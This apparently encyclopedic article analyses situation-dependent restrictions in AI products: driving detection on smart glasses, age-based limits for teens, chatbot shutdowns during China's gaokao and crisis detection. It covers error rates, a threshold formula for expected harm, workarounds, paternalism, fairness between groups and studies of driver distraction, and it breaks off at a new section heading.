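# Situation-dependent capability lockouts in AI products and their effects on safety

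## What a situation-dependent lockout is

A situation-dependent lockout is a restriction that an AI product applies because of the user's inferred circumstances, such as driving, age or distress, rather than the content of the request alone. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to compare three nearby restaurants, with photographs and a table of prices, the answer is harmless to a person sitting at home but could distract a person who is driving. A filter that checks only the text of the request cannot distinguish these cases, because the text is identical.

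A situation-dependent lockout withholds an answer because of who would receive it or when, even though the answer itself may be harmless. More familiar chatbot restrictions depend on content. A chatbot that withholds instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, withholds them from everyone because they are dangerous whoever reads them. Many products combine the two kinds of restriction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a ban on romantic roleplay for anyone the company's software estimates to be under 18, so the restriction depends on both the request and a guess about the user's age.

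### The five parts

A lockout has a trigger, an inference, a threshold, a restriction and an override. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, smart glasses with a small screen and a voice assistant called Meta AI, illustrates all five. Meta warns in its safety guide that images on the display may block the wearer's view and that focusing on them may be distracting. The glasses therefore have a driving detection setting.

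The trigger is the signal, or combination of signals, that switches the lockout on. Here it is high-speed movement. The glasses detect it through a paired phone, so the wearer has to give the Meta AI app access to the phone's motion data. According to Meta's help page, driving detection does not turn on without a paired phone.

The inference is the step from the signal (the phone is moving fast) to a belief about the person (the wearer is probably driving). This is the weak step because a passenger moves as fast as the driver, and Meta acknowledges that the feature may come on for passengers.

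The threshold is how strong the signal must be before the product acts. Meta doesn't specify a speed, and says phones vary in how quickly, and under what circumstances, they recognise high-speed movement. A threshold low enough to catch drivers in slow traffic would probably also catch some runners, and raising it to exclude the runners would miss those drivers. No speed threshold can distinguish a driver from a passenger in the same car, so handling passengers differently requires another signal or an override.

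The restriction is what the user loses. When driving detection turns on, the glasses switch to an audio-only mode in which notifications no longer light up the display and Meta AI answers in speech. The restriction is partial because the wearer can still wake the display with a double tap.

The override is an approved way for someone wrongly locked out to lift the lockout. A wearer can turn off audio-only mode by saying "Hey Meta, I'm a passenger." Meta describes no check on whether the statement is true, so it presumably works for a driver too. The wearer can also switch off the whole feature in the phone app. The feature may be off by default, since the safety guide lists turning on driving detection as a precaution wearers can take.

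### Hard blocks, defaults and substitutions

A hard block is a restriction that the user cannot lift from within the product. Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented personas, has one for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, facing several lawsuits that accused it of endangering children, would end "open-ended" chats for these users by 25 November 2025 and limit the chats to two hours a day until then. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the block as in force from that date. A 16-year-old can still make videos and stories with the characters but has no setting that restores the chats.

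A default restriction is on at the start, but the user can switch it off. For example, OpenAI's Study Hours let a teenager or parent pick times when Study Mode is on by default. Study Mode offers guiding questions and steps instead of a finished answer. A default like this does little to stop a determined user. It is useful for people who would not have bothered to choose a setting, and it is only a minor inconvenience to anyone it restricts by mistake.

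Substitution means replacing the withheld capability with a safer form of it. In CarPlay, Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's screen, chatbots such as ChatGPT must work mainly by voice and should not show text or images in reply, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (2026). Passing a distressed user's message to a stricter model is also a substitution. The term describes what the user gets instead, while "hard block" and "default restriction" describe who can undo the change, so one lockout can be both a substitution and a default. An example is the audio-only mode of Meta's glasses, for a wearer who has driving detection on, because it replaces the screen with speech and the wearer can override it with a spoken sentence.

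### Where the idea comes from

The term "lockout" is older than AI products. Donald Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, describes lockouts as one of several forcing functions, which are physical constraints that make failure at one stage prevent the next step. An interlock forces operations into the right order. For example, a microwave oven loses power when its door opens. A lock-in keeps an operation going, as when a program will not close until the user has decided what to do with unsaved work. A lockout keeps a person out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. Norman's example is a gate on the ground floor of a stairwell. People fleeing a fire tend to run down past the exit and into the basement, where they may be trapped, and the gate stops them.

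That gate is always there for everyone, and it doesn't depend on a guess about who is on the stairs. One of Norman's interlocks, the dead man's switch on trains and lawn mowers, is a forerunner of lockouts that do depend on such a guess. The machine runs only while the operator holds the switch down. Pressure on the switch is taken as a sign that the operator is conscious and in control, much as speed is taken as a sign of driving. Some operators faked this sign by tying the control down or putting a weight on the pedal, and designers responded with switches that need medium pressure, repeated presses, or an answer to a query.

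Norman argues that forcing functions can be a nuisance in normal use, so many people deliberately disable them and lose the safety benefit. He admires the stairwell gate because it is awkward enough to make people notice that they are leaving the ground floor, but not so awkward that they prop it open. If the same is true of AI products, and there is no obvious reason why it should not be, wrongly triggered lockouts can reduce safety as well as annoy people. A passenger who has lost the display on ten train journeys may turn driving detection off for good, and then have no protection when driving.

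### Triggers that need no guess about the person

A product has to infer from indirect signs whether a person is driving, how old they are or whether they are in distress, but it can check the time directly. Chinese chatbots are a clear case of a lockout based on time, though they are at the edge of the definition above because the companies restricted everyone instead of trying to identify the people the lockout was aimed at.

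About 13.4 million people sat the gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, in June 2025. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025), a Bloomberg article, reported that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but did not answer questions about a photographed test paper. Several of the chatbots displayed a message saying this was to keep the exam fair.

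The companies used different triggers for the lockout. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Kimi rejected every image in 2025, while Doubao would identify an ordinary landscape but reject an exam question. Kimi's lockout therefore depended on the time and on whether the user sent an image. Doubao also had to infer what the image contained, but not anything about the user. TechSpot described a case in which Doubao repeated its refusal after the user insisted that a question had nothing to do with an exam. The lockouts also affected some university students, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

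The shutdown returned in 2026, when 12.9 million students took the exam, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). In late May, the main platforms told the state broadcaster CCTV that they would apply special controls to exam-related features. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that the block would apply only during exam hours and would not affect everyday questions, and that homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers. 伍 and 霍 (2026), two journalists from the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, tested the block for *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* ("Is AI photo problem-solving disabled during the gaokao?"). At 8:30 on the first morning, they stood outside an exam site in Shenzhen and sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper. On an iPhone, they received a message that the function was closed for the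 exam and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, they were told only that the image did not qualify and the upload had failed. After the exam began, they sent the same screenshot to Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek and also got no answers.

The press tests show that the block was in place on the products the reporters tried, but they did not compare cheating with and without it. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) quotes the law professor Xie Yongjiang, who argues that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in the running of the exam. Asia Business Daily also reports objections from sceptics on Chinese social media, who say that security was already extremely strict. Candidates may not bring phones into the room, and the authorities use signal jammers. On that view, the lockout matters only when someone has already got past the other defences, for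 example by getting a picture of the paper out to a helper.

### Two kinds of error

A product that has to guess whether someone is in the situation can miss someone who is or restrict someone who is not. Sensitivity is the share of people in the situation whom the system correctly detects. The false positive rate is the share of people not in the situation whom the system wrongly treats as being in it. The base rate is the share of all users or sessions in which the situation really holds, and it does not depend on the detector.

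The arithmetic is easier with counts. Imagine 10,000 sessions with a pair of smart glasses, in 500 of which the wearer is driving, so that the base rate is 5%. Let the detector have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. (These figures are invented for the illustration.)

| | Locked out | Not locked out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not driving | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
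| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The detector catches nine drivers in ten. Yet of the 1,400 lockouts only 450, or 32%, fall on a driver, because one tenth of a very large group is more people than nine tenths of a small one. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of lockouts that fall on the right person is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

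If the base rate rises to 50% and the detector stays the same, the share climbs to 90%. The same software can therefore be quite precise among people whose phones have just connected to a car, for example, but a nuisance where the base rate is lower.

A single accuracy figure hides all this. The detector in the table is right in 9,000 sessions out of 10,000. A product with no lockout would protect nobody, yet it would be right in 9,500 because most people are not driving.

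Moving the threshold usually trades one error for the other, since a stricter test wrongly locks out fewer passengers but misses more drivers. The exam-hours shutdown is an extreme case because it restricted everyone who sent exam questions to the participating chatbots, so its sensitivity and false positive rate were both 100%. Restricting everyone is tolerable for a few hours on a few days in June, but doing so permanently would amount to withdrawing the feature.

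### Ways out and ways round

An override lets the person affected correct some errors, and the effort it takes varies a good deal. A passenger wearing Meta's glasses only has to say one sentence. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Character.AI looks at account data first, and that an adult it takes for a minor can send a selfie, with further checks only if the selfie fails. The block is just as strict for an actual 16-year-old, because the override corrects the judgement about age and doesn't change the rule for minors. OpenAI's age prediction estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is under 18, and users can correct it through an age check, though OpenAI does not offer the check to every account. The lockouts during the gaokao apparently had no override.

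A workaround is an unapproved way of keeping the capability, such as borrowing a phone, giving a false birth date or tying down a dead man's switch. The difference between an override and a workaround can depend on whether the user is telling the truth. For example, "I'm a passenger" is an override when a passenger says it and a workaround when the driver does. Making an override easy for honest users also makes it easy for dishonest ones, but requiring proof burdens people who have done nothing wrong, some of whom will have no suitable document or will not want to hand one over.

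Displacement is a shift of the risky activity to another device, product or method that the lockout does not cover. A driver whose glasses have switched to speech may pick up a phone and read the answer there, which could well be worse than glancing at the display. The gaokao block would have the same problem if it did not cover every capable chatbot, and in late May 2026 Baidu was still saying that it had received no instruction to restrict its model, according to City News Service. A company's own logs will not normally show displacement, because use of the blocked function falls whether people stop the activity or move it elsewhere.

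Distraction experiments can show whether a function is dangerous in a given situation. Accuracy measurements can show how often a product recognises that situation, and audits with test accounts can show whether the product then applies the promised restriction. Randomised trials can show whether a block changes what people do and how they fare. Before-and-after studies of legally required lockouts can show what happens across a whole population, including workarounds and displacement, but they give less certainty about the cause than trials do.

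## When a lockout lowers expected harm

To decide whether a product should act on a detector, a designer has to weigh the harm the lockout prevents against the harm it causes, because the detector's error rates alone are not enough. In the smart-glasses illustration above, only 32% of lockouts fell on a driver, yet the lockout could still be well worth having if reading at the wheel is very dangerous and a passenger loses very little. A lockout with hardly any false positives could still do harm if the people it catches turn to something worse.

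### Deriving the threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the situation really holds, given everything the product has detected about a user. Four other quantities matter:

- *B* is the net harm averted when the product locks out a person in the situation and that person complies. It is net because the person also loses something, such as a useful message or a conversation they wanted.
- *C* is the cost of locking out someone who is not in the situation.
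- *w* is the share of people in the situation who work around the lockout.
- *D* is the extra harm a workaround causes, compared with having no lockout at all.

*B*, *C* and *D* are amounts of harm in the same unit. Any unit works, because multiplying all three by the same positive number leaves the answer unchanged.

Suppose first that the user is in the situation. A share 1 − *w* of such people comply, and each is better off by *B*. The others work around the lockout, and each is worse off by *D*. On average, locking out a person in the situation therefore averts

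*V* = (1 − *w*)*B* − *wD*.

If the user is not in the situation, the lockout simply costs *C*. Nobody knows which of these is true of a given user, so the designer weights each result by its probability. The lockout lowers expected harm when

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* > 0.

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(*C* + *V*) > *C*, and therefore

*q* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *w*)*B* − *wD*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it applies only if *V* is positive. If *V* is zero or negative, no threshold justifies the lockout, because even people who are certainly in the situation on average gain nothing from it or end up worse off. A designer has to check the sign of *V* before using the formula, because a strongly negative *V* makes the fraction negative, and a careless reader could mistake a negative threshold for permission to lock out everyone.

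Doctors have a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's standard solution, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. The lockout rule without workarounds is the same formula with *C* in place of *H*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how much the resulting thresholds can differ. Clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy.

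Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice, which is an easy mistake with lockouts. Suppose that one in 1,000 driving sessions with the display on would end in a crash, and that a crash does 10,000 units of harm. If *q* is the probability that the wearer is driving, the harm at stake is 10 units, the average over all driving sessions. If *q* is the probability that the wearer is about to crash, the harm at stake is 10,000 units. Combining the probability of a crash with the average harm per session would count the rarity of crashes twice and make the lockout look almost worthless.

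### Workarounds and the break-even point

The invented values *B* = 10, *C* = 1 and *D* = 5 describe a lockout that helps a compliant person in the situation ten times as much as it harms someone locked out by mistake.

| Share who work around it (*w*) | Average harm averted (*V*) | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 0 | none |

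The threshold rises slowly at first and then steeply. If nobody evades the lockout, a 9% chance that the person is driving is enough to justify it. If half of drivers evade it, the product needs a 29% chance, and at two thirds the lockout stops paying altogether. The break-even share is the *w* at which (1 − *w*)*B* equals *wD*, which is

*w* = *B* / (*B* + *D*).

The danger of the workaround therefore matters as much as how common it is. A driver who reads the same answer on a phone propped beside the wheel may be in about as much danger as before, so *D* is near zero and the lockout still helps as long as some people comply. If the driver holds the phone in one hand and looks down at it, *D* could be large. If *D* equals *B*, the break-even share falls to one half.

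An average value of *w* can also mislead, because the people with most to gain from a lockout may be the most likely to evade it. Suppose half of the people in the situation have a *B* of 18 and evade the lockout 60% of the time, while the other half have a *B* of 2 and never evade it. The averages are still *B* = 10 and *w* = 0.3, which would put the threshold at 15%. But the people with most of the potential benefit often evade the lockout, so *V* is 3.1 and the threshold is 24%. A teenager deeply attached to a companion chatbot seems more likely than a casual user to look for another one, which is a reason to measure evasion among heavy users separately. Some trials of phone blocking could do this.

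An easy override changes several of these quantities at once. In the smart-glasses illustration, 450 of the 1,400 lockouts fell on drivers and 950 on other people. If there is no override and a fifth of the drivers pick up a phone instead, *V* is 7, and the lockouts avert 450 × 7 − 950 × 1 = 2,200 units of harm. Now suppose that wearers can restore the display by saying they are passengers, that this halves the harm to honest passengers, and that 30% of drivers lie. More drivers evade the lockout, but they use the glasses as they would have without it, so *D* is zero and *V* is again 7. The harm averted rises to 450 × 7 − 950 × 0.5 = 2,675 units. An override that is easy to abuse can therefore be better than none if the alternative is a more dangerous workaround. With other figures, it could be worse than none.

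### Two illustrations with a million users

If a detector outputs only yes or no, *q* is the same for everyone it flags and equals the share of flags that are correct. That share depends heavily on the base rate. The table compares two hypothetical products with 1,000,000 users each, one with a detector for minors and the other with a detector for people in a suicidal crisis.

| | Minors (illustration) | People in crisis (illustration) |
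|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.15% |
| People in the situation | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Rightly flagged | 88,000 | 1,350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 9,985 |
| Missed | 12,000 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 12% |

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about this share of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The two error rates beside it are assumptions. In a footnote, OpenAI compares detecting such conversations to testing for a rare disease.

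The crisis detector is better than the other detector on both error measures, yet seven out of eight of its flags are wrong. Pollanen (2026) explains this in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It measures how much more often a detector flags someone in the situation than someone outside it. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. For minors, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 17.6, which gives odds of about 2 to 1. For people in crisis, the ratio is 90, but the odds start at 1 to 666. A crisis flag would need a ratio of 666 to be right half the time, which at the same sensitivity means a false positive rate of 0.14% instead of 1%.

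Pollanen was writing about courts that use risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial, but the algebra is general, and so is the proof that recalibration cannot fix the problem. A company can rescale a detector's scores to match the true frequencies, but if the users stay in the same order, this doesn't change how well a cut-off can separate them. Better evidence would help, and so would using the detector where the situation is more common. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined real sessions with a mental health support chatbot and found 6 of 11 flags correct even at a deliberately cautious setting, in a sample where about 1% of sessions were true cases.

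The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on whether it judges users or individual messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is lower than the weekly share of users. If the detector in the illustration judged each message separately with the same error rates, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, model a similar effect for patients who have just left psychiatric hospital. Predicting suicide within a year produces about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction. Predicting it within a single day produces about 4,600, because so few of the deaths fall on any given day.

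For minors, the detector helps in a different way, mostly by sparing adults the restriction. With *B* = 10, *C* = 1 and no workarounds, the threshold is 9%, just below the base rate of 10%. A company without a detector would therefore do slightly better to restrict everyone than to restrict no one, averting 1,000,000 units of harm and causing 900,000. Restricting only flagged users averts 880,000 and causes only 45,000, and just 1.4% of the users left unrestricted are minors. If 30% of minors evade the restriction, the threshold rises to 15%. Restricting everyone then does more harm than good, but restricting only flagged users still averts much more harm than it causes.

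### Why a weak signal can justify a gentle response

The crisis illustration has 9,985 wrong flags and 1,350 right ones, or 7.4 wrong for each right. Acting on the flags lowers expected harm only if *V*, the average gain to a person in crisis, is more than 7.4 times *C*, the harm to a person wrongly flagged. Whether this holds depends on what the product does after flagging someone.

This example, also with invented values, compares two responses to the same flag. One is a substitution, in which a stricter model answers the next few messages. The other is a hard block, which ends the conversation and shuts the user out for a day.

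| | Stricter model | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | 3 | 6 |
| *C* | 0.1 | 2 |
| *w* | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| *D* | 5 | 5 |
| *V* | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Threshold for *q* | 4% | 56% |
| Total effect at *q* = 12% | 2,512 units averted | 17,810 units added |

The hard block has the larger *B* here, on the generous assumption that stopping the conversation prevents more harm than improving it. It still fails badly, because nearly 10,000 people wrongly lose the product for a day and many of those in crisis go elsewhere. Even if *B* were 10 and nobody worked around the block, its threshold would be 17%, above the 12% the detector can achieve. The substitution passes because a person it catches by mistake gets a slightly more careful answer and may not notice. Someone in crisis also has less reason to leave, since the conversation continues. These advantages are presumably part of the appeal of the approach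 OpenAI describes, which sends sensitive conversations to safer models and adds links to crisis helplines.

Researchers on suicide prediction have long argued over the same point. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, describe a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that health services should stop basing interventions on risk assessment and try to give every patient adequate care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that a low share of correct flags may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. (Fazel helped develop one of the prediction models they defend.) They cite Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, who calculated in *Accuracy Requirements for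 Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* how accurate predictions of suicide attempts must be for different responses to be worth their cost. At least 0.8% of flags had to be right for safety planning and telephone calls, and at least 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which uses more resources.

Those percentages do not apply to chatbots. They come from weighing health-care costs against health gains, and they concern predictions of what a patient will do later, whereas a chatbot's detector looks for signs of distress in what the user has already written. But for chatbots too, how accurate a flag has to be depends on what the product does in response. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues more generally that the decision to intervene should depend on the benefit from true positives minus the suitably weighted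 harm from false positives, not on the share of flags that are correct. That calculation may also show that an intervention is not worthwhile for any patient, just as a lockout is not worthwhile for any user when *V* falls to zero.

The rule also accommodates the advice of Nielssen and colleagues. When a response has almost no downside, its threshold can fall below the base rate, and the product then needs no detector. A discreet helpline link in the menu of every account might qualify. Giving all users the stricter model in the table would make sense for this reason alone only if *C* fell from 0.1 to below 0.004.

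### Danger to others, danger to oneself and the protection of children

A lockout may lower expected harm and still wrong the person it restricts. Philosophers discuss this problem as paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit that person. This definition applies quite differently to lockouts for driving, distress and childhood.

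Restricting drivers is easiest to justify, because a distracted driver endangers other people. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on paternalism, held that preventing harm to others was the only good reason to coerce an adult, so someone who accepts Mill's view can still support a driving lockout. Consent may also answer the objection to paternalism, since a wearer who has switched on driving detection has agreed to lose the display at speed. The lockout is harder to justify for passengers, because it neither protects them nor stops them from endangering anyone. The only justification is that the product cannot tell passengers from drivers, which gives the company a reason to keep the burden on passengers small.

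Distressed adults are the most disputed case, because the danger is mainly to themselves. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. A stricter model that checks on the user and mentions a helpline resembles the brief check on the bridge, but only hard paternalism could justify shutting a competent adult out of the product for a day.

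Clinicians have a version of soft paternalism with a more definite test. Teismann and colleagues describe a proposal by Large and Ryan under which coercion is justified only when a patient lacks the capacity to decide, however high the estimated risk of suicide. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them, weigh the options and express a consistent choice. On this view, a very high *q* is not enough to justify a hard block, because *q* is the probability that someone is in crisis, not that they are unable to decide. But crisis and incapacity overlap. Hopelessness and tunnel vision often accompany serious suicidality, and Teismann and colleagues concede that it is hard to say where impaired capacity begins.

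Contractualists ask what people would reasonably agree to, and this offers a way to defend brief interventions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who know they are subject to depression might all agree in advance to short-term measures against suicide, so that any depression can be identified and treated. It is much less clear that they would agree to a block triggered by a detector that is wrong seven times in eight.

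Mill presumed against interfering with an adult of sound mind but reversed that presumption for children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), draws nearly the same line in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. The company's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults", so an adult who wants help with a fictional story depicting a suicide should get it, but a teenager should not. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that by August 2026 OpenAI was automatically applying a teen version to users it detected as under 18.

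The company has to guess the user's age, so it does not know which presumption applies. Altman's policy is to give users the under-18 experience when their age is uncertain. In the terms of the rule, this is a low threshold, and it can be justified if *B* is large compared with *C*. But an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor is restricted for the sake of other people, and cannot be told that it is for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it impure paternalism when the people interfered with include more than the people protected. A quick and private age check therefore matters morally, because it lets these adults regain the treatment they were entitled to from the start.

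Default restrictions raise fewer of these difficulties because the user keeps every option. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defended such measures as libertarian paternalism. In their view, an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, provided they can easily leave. A teenager's Study Mode that switches on at four o'clock is a similar measure if the teenager can switch it off. A hard block needs stronger arguments because the user can't switch it off.

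Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal objections to paternalism. The practical objection is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. A designer applying the rule can answer this with evidence, for example by counting the loss of trust after a wrong lockout as part of *C*. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, argues that reasoning about consequences can establish only a presumption against paternalism, never an absolute ban. The other objection is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not the results are good, so no value of *B* can answer it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define human flourishing, and who is accountable to whom if a system fails or disadvantages certain groups. A company that sets the threshold for its own lockout has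 in practice decided the question of standing for its users.

### When errors fall on some groups more than others

An average false positive rate can conceal large differences between groups. Suppose the million users in the minors illustration fall into two groups of 500,000, with the same share of minors and the same sensitivity, but with a false positive rate of 2% in the first group and 8% in the second. The product still flags 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults in total, but 36,000 of those adults are in the second group. Flags are correct 83% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. Both figures are far above a threshold of 9%, so the lockout satisfies the rule in both groups, and applying the rule does not reveal the disparity.

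Differences of this size occur in practice. Pollanen analysed data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants. Among defendants with no later violent offence on record, the tool had rated 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as high risk for violent reoffending. Pollanen attributes the gap to heavy policing, which adds risk factors to people's records even if they would never reoffend. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Psychiatric News (2021) reported a study suggesting that models of suicide risk may be less accurate for patients who identify as Black or American Indian/Alaskan Native. Such models often rely on health records, which may be a poorer guide for people with less access to care. Age prediction could have a similar weakness if, for instance, the software mistook adults writing in a second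 language for teenagers.

Measuring and correcting the errors for each group helps, but it can't always make a detector treat groups equally by every measure. Pollanen cites a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that when the base rate differs between groups, an imperfect detector cannot have both the same error rates and the same share of correct flags for each group, so a company has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

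Another reply is that the unfairness matters less when the restriction is mild. Pollanen limits the argument to confident decisions about individuals, such as detention, and does not rule out prediction for measures that take nobody's liberty away. Having a stricter model answer a few messages is less serious than jail. The reply is weaker for a lockout that lasts, and weaker still if users must show an identity document to lift it, because the group with more false positives may also contain more people without one. Those people incur *C* more often, and it is higher each time. A designer who calculates the threshold separately for people who cannot use the override may find that the lockout does not lower expected harm for them, even if it does on average.

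### Whether such harms fit on one scale

The rule requires *B*, *C* and *D* to be measured in the same unit, and many people will object that no such unit exists. A death in a collision, a lonely teenager's loss of a companion and an adult's humiliation at being treated as a child do not seem to be different amounts of the same thing.

The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already compared the harms of the two kinds of error. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains this for medicine. A doctor who treats patients once their probability of disease reaches 5% is acting as if leaving the disease untreated were 19 times as bad as treating a healthy person. By the same reasoning, a company that restricts accounts once the probability that the user is a minor reaches 20% is acting as if failing to restrict a minor were four times as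 bad as restricting an adult. The company may never have written that ratio down, but it affects users, who can dispute it more easily once it is public.

The scale can also include autonomy. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to their formula for how heavily the patient counts the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, so two patients with the same test result can reasonably choose differently. A designer could likewise raise *C* to reflect the insult of being overruled as well as the inconvenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory that counts autonomy among the goods to be maximised can lead to the same conclusions as one built on autonomy alone.

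This does not satisfy people who think autonomy is not something to maximise. Kantians often hold that overriding an adult's decision for that adult's own good treats the person merely as a means, however much good it does. The implied ratio does not answer their objection, because making a trade does not show that a company was entitled to make it. A company that shared their view could still use the rule in a limited way. It would first exclude hard blocks meant to protect competent adults from themselves, whatever the value of *q*, and then use the threshold for the remaining decisions, such as when to offer a helpline or how readily to silence a display in a moving car.

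## Experiments on which functions distract drivers

A driver who consults a chatbot may reach for the phone, type a question, read the reply and think about it, and some of these steps are more dangerous than others. A lockout that blocks a harmless step but allows a dangerous one prevents little harm, so its *B* in the rule above is close to zero, however accurately the product detects driving. Most in-car lockouts disable the screen but still allow voice use, so their value depends on whether the danger comes mainly from looking and touching or also from talking.

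### Crash risk while using a phone

The most direct evidence comes from naturalistic studies, which record everyday driving with cameras and sensors fitted to volunteers' cars. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analyses 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage and reports an odds ratio of 3.6 for using a handheld phone. Likelier, a website that compiles risk statistics, lists the study's ratios for separate tasks: 12.2 for dialling, 6.1 for texting, 4.8 for reaching for the phone and 2.2 for talking on it.

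An odds ratio of this kind compares short clips of video from just before crashes with clips of ordinary driving. As an invented example, suppose the crash clips include 18 of drivers using a handheld phone for every 100 of "model driving", in which the driver is alert, sober and attentive, while the ordinary clips include only 5 for every 100. The odds ratio is 18/100 divided by 5/100, or 3.6. Because crashes are rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so a driver is about 3.6 times as likely to crash during a few seconds of phone use as during a few seconds of model driving. The ratio applies only to those seconds, so sending one text in an hour does not raise the chance of crashing in that hour by the same factor.

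The ratio also does not prove that phone use caused the extra crashes, because people who use phones at the wheel may be riskier drivers anyway. *Distracted driving*, Reagan's review for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a year-long study in which the drivers who spent the most time on their phones also had the most crashes and near-crashes. Drivers who speed also use their phones more. The ratio compares phone use with model driving, which makes it larger than a comparison with average driving would.

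Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, largely dealt with this problem by comparing each crash with moments when the same driver was in similar traffic and conditions. They found somewhat lower risks than earlier studies. According to a fact sheet from the AAA Foundation, which published the work, the odds of a crash nearly doubled when drivers were looking at or handling a phone. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* gave a figure of about five times for handling a phone, without adjusting for the driver or the surroundings. Reagan puts the overall range at two to six times. These estimates come from the same recordings of more than 3,000 drivers from 2010 to 2013, so the range mostly reflects different methods of analysis. The recordings predate AI chatbots, so applying the results to chatbots assumes that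 typing to one is much like texting a friend.

The same recordings do not clearly show whether talking on a phone raises crash risk. Reagan cites three analyses that found a significant increase, though one found it only for drivers aged 16 to 29. Two other analyses found no significant increase for handheld calls.

A task can be very dangerous while a driver is doing it and still cause a small share of all crashes. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, gives an odds ratio of 2.56 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 3.88) for browsing, typing or reading messages on a phone, and reports that drivers spend 1.8% of their time doing it. If the association were entirely causal, stopping this activity would prevent roughly 2.7% of crashes (about 1% to 5% across the confidence interval). A lockout that covers only chatbots would prevent some fraction of those crashes.

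The benefit of a lockout also varies between drivers. In *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers*, Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2014) found that dialling was associated with 8.32 times the odds of a crash or near-crash among novices and 2.49 times the odds among experienced drivers. The estimate for novices is imprecise, with an interval from 2.83 to 24.42, but it suggests that the same lockout could benefit novices more.

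### How NHTSA decided which functions to lock

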